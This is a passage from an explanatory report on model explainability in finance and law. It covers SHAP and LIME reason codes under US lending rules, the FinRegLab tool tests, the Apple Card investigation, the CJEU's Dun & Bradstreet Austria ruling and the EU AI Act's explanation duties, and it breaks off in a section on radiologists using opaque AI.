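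Risk ratings can make this harder. An opaque model in an important role gets a high rating and therefore more demanding checks, many of which depend on understanding the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the requirements are strictest for the models least able to meet them. It is reasonable to look harder at models people can't follow, but a problem arises if the checks allow only one kind of evidence.

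Models from vendors add to the difficulty. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models. Under the United Arab Emirates' standards, a bank must treat a third-party model that it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose, which, read literally, would exclude most commercial language models. Japan's regulator, by contrast, accepts that validation may have to use the best information available.

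Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use complex models that perform better, provided that they assess the risks properly and add adequate safeguards. When a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, regulators could restrict it to certain kinds of risk or impose an output floor, which limits the damage from errors that nobody can find. For example, if the standard formula requires $100 million of capital and the bank's model produces a figure of $55 million, a 70% floor means the bank must hold at least $70 million.

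The paper also summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors on other ways to restrict opaque models. An insurer can limit a complex model to challenging or fine-tuning a traditional one, or make sure that a system fails safely or passes unfamiliar cases to a person. These measures resemble the envelopment that the Danish agency practised.

A bank can estimate what a strict requirement would cost. Suppose the developers remove the status code and retrain the fraud network, which now catches 150 of the 200 frauds. A readable model catches 130 with the same number of false alarms. If the average fraud costs $300, the network saves an extra $6,000 per 100,000 payments, or about $22 million a year for a bank that processes a million payments a day. If the readable model caught 149, the network would save only about $1 million more a year, and the bank might prefer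 the model its staff can follow. Rudin's research on structured data suggests that the gap will often be small, so a bank should measure it before asking for an exception.

The case for flexibility is fairly strong for fraud detection, because the bank soon learns about most of the frauds it missed and can ask customers whether the payments it blocked were genuine. The case is weaker for lending, because the bank usually doesn't find out which refusals were wrong. A bank that refuses credit also has a legal duty to give the applicant reasons, however well the model performs.

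A common objection to explanation tools, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge, is that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful and unstable, and that there is no known correct explanation to check them against. They also cite Bordt and colleagues, who argue that such explanations are too ambiguous and open to manipulation to work when the people involved have opposing interests.

This objection weakens the case for both strict and flexible requirements. If explanations are unreliable, a rule that demands them may mainly produce paperwork, but a bank also can't use SHAP charts as the safeguard that makes an opaque model acceptable. Better safeguards work even when the explanation is wrong, such as output floors, limits on automatic blocking, and comparisons with later outcomes. Explanations are still useful for identifying possible problems that the bank can test. SHAP pointed to the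 status code in the fraud network, but the drop from 180 to 90 detected frauds proved the problem.

### How finance staff rank explainability

Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 people between April and November 2025 about what matters most when a financial firm uses AI. Ten of them worked at five commercial banks, five worked at companies that sell AI, and the other five worked at consultancies, development banks and an electronic money issuer. Each interviewee ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, then explained the ranking.

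The researchers used the rankings to start discussion and did not analyse them statistically, so there is no meaningful average ranking. They concluded from the interviewees' reasons that accuracy and compliance are prerequisites. Some interviewees ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding came next, since it determined whether people would use a system that was already accurate and compliant. Cost and speed were usually secondary, though they could still decide whether a project was feasible. One project manager said nobody would use a model that took an hour to answer.

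These categories overlap, even though they are ranked separately. The consultant who said firms could not get approval without explainability was treating explainability as part of compliance. A firm that ranks compliance first and ease of understanding third may therefore still require explanations, but ones written for auditors.

Business staff at one bank, who were used to regression coefficients, couldn't understand the SHAP charts that a data scientist showed them for a new credit model. To explain the charts, the data scientist grouped the inputs by whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex. The bank adopted the model, and its credit card base grew by 40%. The grouping probably helped the staff accept the model, but the growth doesn't show that they understood it. The categories also leave out how much each input matters and how inputs combine, which a validator would need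 to know.

Two project managers at another bank said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority don't allow black-box models, such as neural networks, in decision-making. This seems too strong, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that some authorities now accept or recognise the use of AI in calculating regulatory capital, and that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning this way. Staff who believe in a ban may still reject a model that their regulator would have considered. By contrast, an interviewee from an AI vendor said that regulators in a market with weak rules rarely asked how a model worked. If banks explain their models mainly because supervisors ask, the softer wording of SR 26-2 could lead them to put in less effort.

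Most of the sample was European, and the researchers could not verify what interviewees told them. The interviews are better evidence of how staff justify their priorities than of which models banks reject.

Researchers who studied four uses of AI at two Dutch financial companies also concluded that explainability depends on much more than the choice of method. They found that developers, users and managers faced a wide range of technical and social issues during development. They recommend planning for explanations from the start, especially when the risks are high. In the fraud example, before choosing the neural network, the bank would agree with the validators and investigators on what they need to know. Any vendor's contract would also need to give the bank the right to inspect the inputs, because the bank has much less bargaining power once it has paid for the model.

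### TRACE: monitoring explanations after approval

A validator may approve a model whose explanations are good enough at launch but get worse as customers and fraudsters change their behaviour. In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026), an independent researcher, proposes measuring this decline regularly and calls the decisions that a firm can't explain to its required standard "explainability debt".

The method gives every explanation in a sample of decisions a quality score:

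Q = 0.5 × EC + 0.3 × CMC + 0.2 × TS

Explanation confidence (EC) measures how much of the variation in the prediction the top few inputs account for. Cross-method consistency (CMC) measures how closely the SHAP and LIME rankings of the inputs agree. Temporal stability (TS) measures whether similar decisions receive similar explanations over time. Suppose a blocked payment scores 0.80, 0.40 and 0.90 on the three. After weighting, its quality score is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.70. If the bank requires at least 0.75 and no other available method does better, the payment counts towards the debt. The overall debt score is the share of sampled decisions that fall short in this way.

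Pathak describes using the method on one fraud detection system, a neural network that processed 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. Auditors asked why it had denied a particular transaction. The team had SHAP and LIME but could not show that the explanation met the required standard. Pathak found that 23% of the system's decisions fell short, equivalent to 11,500 transactions a day. The share was 62% among transactions above $10,000, a difference that could not be seen from the overall figure.

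Pathak also fitted a straight line to the weekly scores and reports that it could have predicted the audit failure six months ahead. But the published figures are inconsistent. Pathak reports that the debt score rose by 0.008 a week and that the line would reach the limit of 0.25 in week 50. At that rate, rising from zero to 0.25 takes only about 31 weeks, so the line would have been below zero for the first 18 weeks, which is impossible for a share of decisions. Pathak does not name the firm and describes only one system, so the account is weak evidence that other banks could make such forecasts.

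The quality score also has no component that directly tests whether an explanation is faithful or whether anyone understood it. Two of its components would give a higher score to software that gave the same reasons for every blocked payment. If a bank set its managers a target for the debt score, its explanations might become more uniform without becoming more accurate.

Monitoring explanations is still useful, and a bank can do it without the full formula. Each month, validators could run a deletion test on the explanations for a random sample of blocked payments, with extra cases above $10,000. They could also count how many of the network's errors investigators catch in a set of past cases. A rise in failed tests or missed errors would give the bank a reason to review the network, even if its accuracy had not changed.

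## Reasons given to refused borrowers in the United States

A refused borrower usually gets only one letter of explanation, whereas a bank's validators can keep asking questions about a model. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Regulation B sets out the details. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision, and it covers both business and personal credit.

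### The duty to give specific reasons

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

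The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, interprets the duty in an official commentary. The section on notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Each reason must accurately describe a factor the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

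Another example in the commentary is a reason that is accurate but almost useless to someone who wants to qualify next time. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must write "age of automobile", even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The applicant can't tell from this whether the car is too old or too new. Buying a newer one on credit would add to their debts and might make another refusal more likely. The reason is more helpful if the lender has the wrong car on file, because the applicant can then correct the mistake. The CFPB has described correcting mistakes as one purpose of the notices, along with preventing discrimination and helping people improve their credit.

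### From SHAP values to reason codes

Lenders usually give their reasons as reason codes, standard phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) divide the work into finding the inputs that drove the refusal and translating them into these phrases.

Suppose the lender replaces its two-input loan model with one that has nine inputs. The new model again predicts a default risk of 0.60 for an applicant, and the average for the reference group is again 0.10, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.50 among the nine inputs.

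The lender first has to choose a reference group. Under the commentary, it can compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The main reason can change with the reference group, as it did in the two-input model, so a lender may be able to choose between two lawful main reasons. This lender uses all applicants as its reference group.

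It then groups related inputs and adds up their credits:

| Group | Credit to each input | Total | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | Share of card limits in use 0.09, total balance 0.08, growth in balance 0.05 | 0.22 | Card balances too high |
| Late payments | 30 days late 0.07, 60 days late 0.07, 90 days late 0.06 | 0.20 | Late payments on credit accounts |
| Recent applications | Applications in the past six months 0.10 | 0.10 | Too many recent applications for credit |
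| Credit history | Age of oldest account 0.06 | 0.06 | Credit history too short |
| Income | Monthly income −0.08 | −0.08 | None, because income lowered the risk |

Without grouping, recent applications would rank first at 0.10, although card debt added more than twice as much to the risk. The applicant might then stop applying for credit but leave the card balances unchanged.

Next, the lender ranks only the groups that raised the risk. If it ranked all the groups by size and ignored the minus sign, income would replace credit history in fourth place. The notice would then list income as a reason for refusal, even though it had helped the applicant.

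Finally, the lender translates the groups into words. "Late payments on credit accounts" is easy to understand, but it doesn't tell the applicant which accounts were involved or how late the payments were. More precise wording would help the applicant but reveal more about the model to competitors. Blattner and Spiess point out that a lender with a complex model may lose more information at this step, because it has to compress hundreds of inputs into about four phrases.

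Some reasons come from the lender's own rules rather than from the model. If the lender automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason, whatever the SHAP values are.

### The CFPB's circulars and the current rules

In its 2022 circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Blattner and Spiess note that the bureau also told lenders to validate the accuracy of explanations that only approximate a model, but didn't suggest how.

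A second circular dealt with the sample form in Regulation B, which lists 23 reasons and leaves space for another, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The CFPB (2023) wrote that lenders could not rely on this list if it lacked the real reasons, and generally could not hide specific reasons behind vague ones. Lenders could not just pick the closest phrase. For example, if a model refused someone because their card balances had grown quickly, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would be wrong, even though both concern the applicant's ability to pay.

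The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The bureau said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It said its guidance had often gone beyond the law, but didn't identify an error in either circular, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

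The withdrawal didn't remove the duty to give reasons, because that duty comes from the law and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. In 2026 the CFPB issued two final rules amending the regulation. KPMG (2026) reports that one narrowed the collection of data on small business lending, and the other established that ECOA does not authorise liability for disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. The second rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July 2026. The commentary on Regulation B still requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored.

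The second rule may make the notices less useful against discrimination. If "length of residence" leads to more refusals among one ethnic group, the stated reason can help people notice the pattern, but the CFPB no longer considers the pattern alone a violation of ECOA. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree.

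Lenders still have a reason to follow the commentary, because doing so in good faith protects them from civil liability. But neither the commentary nor the 2022 circular specifies a test for whether a SHAP value or any other attribution is accurate enough to put on a notice.

### How FinRegLab and Stanford tested the tools

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford's business school, developed such tests with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology. They published their results in 2022 and updated them in 2023. At the time of the update, they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial explanation tools under US lending rules. JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth were among the funders.

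The researchers used a credit bureau's records of people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, with about 313,000 people in the training data and 338,000 in the test data. The models predicted whether an applicant would seriously default on any credit card within two years. About 15% of the people whose outcome was known seriously defaulted. The data contained 652 inputs, such as late payments, balances and length of credit history. They left out credit scores, location and estimated income.

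They built four models of their own:

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

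The complex models were more accurate, which seems to contradict Rudin's view that readable models usually perform about as well on this kind of data. But the simple models had far fewer inputs, and the researchers didn't refine them as a lender would. Companies that took part in the study built six more models, all with an AUC of at least 0.844. One used only 20 inputs and a method designed to be easier to interpret. Its AUC was therefore at most 0.027 below XGBoost's, so a lender may not have to choose between an ordinary regression and a black box.

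For the reason notices, the researchers selected 3,000 people with an XGBoost-predicted default risk above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies and four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME each identified the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

Nobody knew the correct answers, so Blattner and Spiess tested faithfulness, which they call fidelity, in two indirect ways. First, they looked for a "neighbour", another applicant with nearly the same values for the four inputs, and checked whether the model would refuse that person too. If it approved the neighbour, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. Second, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. They compared the results with those for four random inputs.

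### What the tests found

Four of the tools ranked inputs by their SHAP values and selected those that raised the risk most. Three used LIME. The table shows the averages.

| | SHAP, counting only inputs that raised the risk | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
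| Logistic regression: neighbours approved (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, these SHAP tools were much better than LIME, which was barely better than chance. In the second test, changing the inputs LIME identified even raised the predicted risk slightly on average. The inputs identified by the four SHAP tools had more effect than the inputs most correlated with them, which is a harder comparison than one with random inputs.

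The remaining two tools used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their values, ignoring the minus sign. With one of them, the complex models approved 24% of the neighbours. Two of the three LIME versions also ignored the sign, which may explain part of LIME's poor results. It can't explain the whole difference, because the models still approved 20% of neighbours with the best LIME version, compared with 6% with the worst of the other four SHAP tools.

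For the logistic regression, the two tests gave conflicting results about which method was better. LIME may have done well in the second test because its straight-line approximation suits a model that is close to a straight line. A lender with a simple model therefore couldn't choose between SHAP and LIME from these results alone.

The commercial tools were not significantly better than the open-source ones. How a lender ranked the inputs mattered more than whether it had paid for the software. The best tools did well on both simple and complex models, but a bad choice of tool did more harm when the model was complex.

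Good tools still often gave different reasons for the same applicant and the same model. Blattner and Spiess compared the lists of four inputs that pairs of tools produced. Two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 inputs for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models, where two LIME tools shared only 0.3. Two lenders with identical models could therefore send the same applicant quite different reasons, and both might comply with Regulation B, which doesn't require a particular method.

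The researchers conclude that grouping related inputs and allowing for correlations removes most of the disagreement between the better tools on complex models. Their figures only partly support this. When they sorted the inputs into 14 categories, such as credit utilisation and severe delinquency, agreement between the better SHAP tools rose only from 1.8 to 2.3. It reached 3.1 with only four categories based on loan type, such as mortgage or credit card, but "credit card" alone would hardly be a specific reason for a refusal. The inputs the tools named were at least more closely correlated than random pairs, so some of the different answers probably described the same problem.

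### Reasons for refusal are not advice

Changing the four inputs usually didn't reverse the decision. Even with the best tool, the complex models approved only 15% of applicants after the changes, partly because each input had a small effect and partly because many applicants were far above the 10% limit.

In a separate task, Blattner and Spiess asked companies to find changes that would get each person approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of eight changes per person, which were enough for 80% of applicants. For XGBoost, they suggested an average of 62, which were enough for only 36%. One company got 98% of applicants approved by XGBoost, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person. Another got everyone approved by the logistic regression with four changes each, but about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had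 observed in a year.

The task may have made approval look harder than it is. Someone who pays off a credit card improves several inputs at once, but the companies had no information about which inputs tend to change together. Applicants can also undo an improvement, for example by replacing card debt with a personal loan.

For about a third of applicants, none of the inputs in a company's reasons for refusal appeared in its route to approval. A lender can therefore give accurate reasons that are poor advice. For instance, an applicant might be a high risk mainly because of a default five years ago, but be able to improve their chances only by reducing their card balances. Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the default, but not the balances unless they were also a principal reason for the refusal.

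### What another lender can learn from the study

The study gives a lender good reason to try SHAP before LIME on a complex model, and to check whether its software ignores the minus sign. It doesn't show which vendor to choose, because the researchers kept the results anonymous. The best tools did better than the alternatives in these tests, but the study doesn't show that they find the true reasons.

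A tool could pass the first test by naming an input that the model hardly uses but that is closely correlated with one it relies on, because neighbours who matched on the named input would tend to match on the other as well. A lender needs the second test to detect this.

The study also left out the final step, translating inputs into reason codes. The credit bureau had required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, and few of the companies offered translation. A lender could choose an excellent tool and still send misleading letters if someone assigned "growth in card balances" to a reason code about income. The study also did not have any applicants read a notice.

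The data were more than ten years old when the updated study appeared, and the models were less refined than those lenders use. A lender would do better to repeat both tests on its own model than to rely on the published percentages. Its validators could then show a sample of finished notices to people who haven't seen the files and ask them what they think the applicant did wrong. If the answers don't match the inputs that led to the refusals, the lender needs to change its reason codes.

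### The Apple Card investigation

Even when a bank can explain its decisions, its customers may not get an explanation they can accept. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and on what terms. In November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service couldn't explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple said he too had received much better terms than his wife, and many people suspected that the bank's algorithm discriminated against women.

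The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The department, which regulates banks in the state, analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank that issued the card to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department. In every case the bank could identify the factors responsible, such as income, debt, missed payments and credit score, and none was unlawful.

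The department did find deficiencies in customer service and transparency. It pointed out that the law required lenders to give reasons only when they refused credit, not when they approved a card with a low limit. The bank also made new customers wait six months before they could appeal against their limit.

The regulator could therefore get an explanation that the customers could not. It was adequate for checking whether the bank had used unlawful factors or departed from its own credit policy. The report doesn't describe any test of whether the factors given accurately reflected the bank's model, so it is better evidence that the decisions were lawful than that the explanations were complete.

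A list of factors might not have satisfied the customers, who wanted to know why they had received less credit than their spouses. Comparing them with all applicants, or with those who had barely passed, would not have answered that. The department found that couples who shared their finances often had different credit records. In some cases only one spouse was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. "Your husband has a mortgage in his name and you do not" would have been a much better answer than "limited credit history", though a bank would probably need the husband's permission to give it.

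Within days of the complaints, the bank reviewed the two women's files, raised their limits to match their husbands', and ended the six-month wait. These changes may have made the original limits look arbitrary to everyone else.

In June 2020 the two companies introduced Path to Apple Card, a programme for refused applicants. Applicants invited by the bank receive a list of steps, such as paying on time and reducing their card debt, and get a card if they complete them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card.

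The programme avoids the main difficulty in Blattner and Spiess's task. Applicants don't have to work out how hundreds of inputs will affect a score, because the bank has promised to approve anyone who completes the steps. To make such a promise safely, a bank needs evidence that people who complete the steps go on to repay their debts.

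## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the EU's top court requires of an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. This right to an explanation isn't limited to credit decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted the phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, a dispute that began with a phone contract costing €10 a month.

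### The refused phone contract

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer, identified only as CK, whose contract a mobile phone company refused to sign or extend. The company refused because a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), had used an automated assessment to rate her as insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already disclosed.

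D&B had told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this didn't let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score, and that D&B hadn't adequately justified withholding more. The ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying D&B had done enough, so she went to the Vienna Administrative Court.

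The Vienna court noticed that the score D&B had disclosed showed very good credit standing, although CK had been refused on the assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The "equal weighting" explanation may therefore have described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

A court-appointed expert concluded that D&B had to disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, D&B would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

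Before ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU decided a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that the phone company made the final choice.

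### How the court read the GDPR

The CJEU began by comparing translations of the GDPR. Some call for useful or relevant information, while others stress the information's importance. The English "meaningful" can mean both intelligible and valuable. The court decided these meanings complement each other. It read "logic" broadly, as the procedure and principles for using someone's data to reach a result.

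The court then considered why people need this information. The GDPR lets them express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it. The court concluded that they have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. It therefore has to be faithful as well as understandable. D&B had to explain how the real assessment produced its result, and why that result differed from the one it had given CK. The court added that complexity doesn't relieve a company of this duty. It didn't specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful.

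Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list would have let a specialist recalculate CK's score, but it might not have helped CK understand it. The judgment doesn't stop a company from supplying a formula along with a plainer explanation.

For profiling like D&B's, the CJEU suggested that one option could be a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result. It left the Vienna court to judge whether that would be sufficient.

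### Three explanations of one score

Suppose a credit agency estimates the risk that a customer won't pay, and a phone company refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%. The agency's model uses only the number of unpaid bills on record and the number of times the customer has moved in the past three years. A customer with two unpaid bills and three moves has a risk of 40%. When she asks why, the agency could send her one of these explanations:

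- Formula: "Risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 0.9 × unpaid bills + 0.6 × moves."
- List of factors: "We considered your unpaid bills and how often you have moved."
- Counterfactual: "We recorded two unpaid bills and three moves. With one unpaid bill, your risk would have been 21% and the phone company would have accepted you. With two moves, it would have been 27% and the company would still have refused you."

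The formula is perfectly faithful, but it would probably fail the court's test because most customers couldn't use it. The agency could make the same model much easier to read by giving three points for each unpaid bill and two for each move. On this scale, the phone company refuses anyone with ten points or more, and the customer has 12. A table of these points produces exactly the same decisions as the formula and might well pass, since the court objected to complex formulas rather than to all arithmetic.

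The list identifies the data the agency used, as the CJEU requires, but doesn't show how those data led to the refusal. D&B gave CK slightly more, because it also described the weighting, and the Austrian court still found the explanation insufficient. A US lender, by contrast, would be allowed to give only the factors.

The counterfactual has the best chance of meeting the court's requirements. It shows the customer that one unpaid bill made the difference, so she knows what to dispute if one of the bills isn't hers. The GDPR gives her a separate right to see the agency's data about her and have errors corrected.

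But the agency could still choose its counterfactual selectively, like the bank in Martens and colleagues' example that concealed the role of gender. The CJEU requires that people can understand which of their data the agency used, which should prevent this if the agency complies. Sending a full list of the data with a counterfactual is therefore safer than sending either alone.

The agency may also not know the phone company's limit. In that case it can explain how the score would have changed, but only the phone company can say whether the customer would have got the contract.

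### Trade secrets

Austrian law supported D&B's refusal to say more because, as a rule, it denied people access to information if disclosure would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. A company's legitimate secrets can limit people's right to their data, but they don't justify withholding all information. Someone has to weigh the interests in each case, and national law can't fix the outcome in advance.

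A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

In the example, the agency would show the authority its formula. The authority might let the agency keep the weights of 0.9 and 0.6 secret, but order it to send the counterfactual. Even then, the exact percentages could reveal the weights, because someone who knows the general form of the formula can work out from 40% and 21% that an unpaid bill has a weight of about 0.9. The agency could protect its formula better by saying only whether each change would have led to acceptance.

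This procedure could also help test the Vienna court's suspicion that D&B's information was wrong. CK can't check an explanation against a formula she hasn't seen, and the CJEU didn't say she must receive the expert's list of other scores. An authority that has the formula can run her data through it and compare the result with what the company told her.

That takes expertise and can take years. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, after which the case still had to return to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract, so most depend on companies to give explanations without a court order. On 11 March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make companies aware of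 the right to information about credit scoring.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the law lists high-risk uses, including credit assessment, and Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
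| Who explains | The company responsible for processing the data | The provider, which develops the system | The deployer, which uses the system |
| Who receives it | The person the decision is about | The deployer | The person the decision affects |
| What they receive | The procedure and principles actually applied | Enough to interpret the output and use it appropriately | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
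| Where it applies | Decisions by automated means alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | All high-risk systems | Decisions with such effects that rely on the output of most Annex III systems |
| Date | Already applies | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I | 2 August 2026, but possibly with little effect before December 2027 |

Article 13 covers information passed between companies. According to Holistic AI's *Article 13*, a system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output, and must come with clear and complete instructions. A lender that buys a scoring system would learn from the instructions what a score of 40% means and when not to rely on it. The article does not give the lender's customers a right to the instructions.

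Article 86 gives customers their own right to an explanation, but according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. If a computer alone refuses a loan, the GDPR will usually apply instead. Article 86 matters more when a person makes the decision. If a loan officer reads a risk score, a payslip and a letter from the applicant before refusing, the GDPR right may not apply, but under Article 86 the lender would have to explain what part the score played. Commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that the article may have limited practical impact because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

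In July 2026, the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed Article 13 for Annex III systems by 16 months. It didn't postpone Article 86, which therefore follows the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date stayed the same.

On paper, people can already use Article 86. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption covers every credit-scoring system now in use. A court might read it more narrowly, but for now someone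 refused a loan has a much firmer claim under the GDPR.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" in the GDPR should also apply to Article 86 of the AI Act. Both laws use the word, and both aim to help people exercise their rights. This is a good argument for requiring explanations that people can understand and use.

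BEUC also wants the explanations to help people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. That requirement is harder to derive from an article that mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Few companies would volunteer evidence of their own breaches, so the authorities are more likely to find it through an inspection. A more practical proposal would require a company that believes it owes no explanation to give its reasons by a fixed deadline, a rule CK could have used against D&B.

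### What firms find unclear

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI between December 2024 and March 2025 for *From Regulation to Interaction*. The experts' main complaint was that the AI Act requires transparency without defining how much is enough. An account executive at a software company said the Act "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Others wanted explicit standards, or separate rules for each sector.

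The experts also doubted that firms could meet the requirements with the tools and staff they had. The head of an AI training company said that tools such as SHAP were too technical for most users, and three interviewees thought that many organisations lacked the skills to use explanation tools properly. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output. A provider could therefore attach SHAP charts to its instructions and still not know whether it had met this requirement. Several interviewees expected firms to respond to the uncertainty with superficial explanations that only nominally met the rules.

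Eight interviewees are too few to show how common these problems are, and the researchers had contacted 50 people. The interview questions also invited criticism by asking which parts of the Act were unclear and what challenges people faced. But the EU later gave the main complaint some support when it postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards and guidance meant to help firms comply were late.

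Some interviewees recommended regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test ways of complying under a regulator's supervision. A credit agency could use one to test its explanations against the CJEU's judgment, which is more specific than Article 13. It could show customers the counterfactual about unpaid bills and moves, then ask them which data counted and whether one fewer move would have been enough. If many said that one fewer move would have been enough, the agency would need to rewrite the explanation, even though every statement in it was true.

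## Radiologists and client advisers working with opaque AI

A credit agency that owes a customer an explanation can inspect its own model, but many professionals use AI tools that someone else built and that they can't inspect. They must either decide how much weight to give the output or present it to a client as a final decision. Researchers have directly observed the first situation in a hospital and the second in a bank, a seed company and a recruitment department.

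### Three AI tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019, and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools built on neural networks. All the tools had done well in published tests, but their results came without explanations. The radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the AI's results.

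| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans, which show the chest in thin slices | Mammograms | One X-ray of a child's hand |
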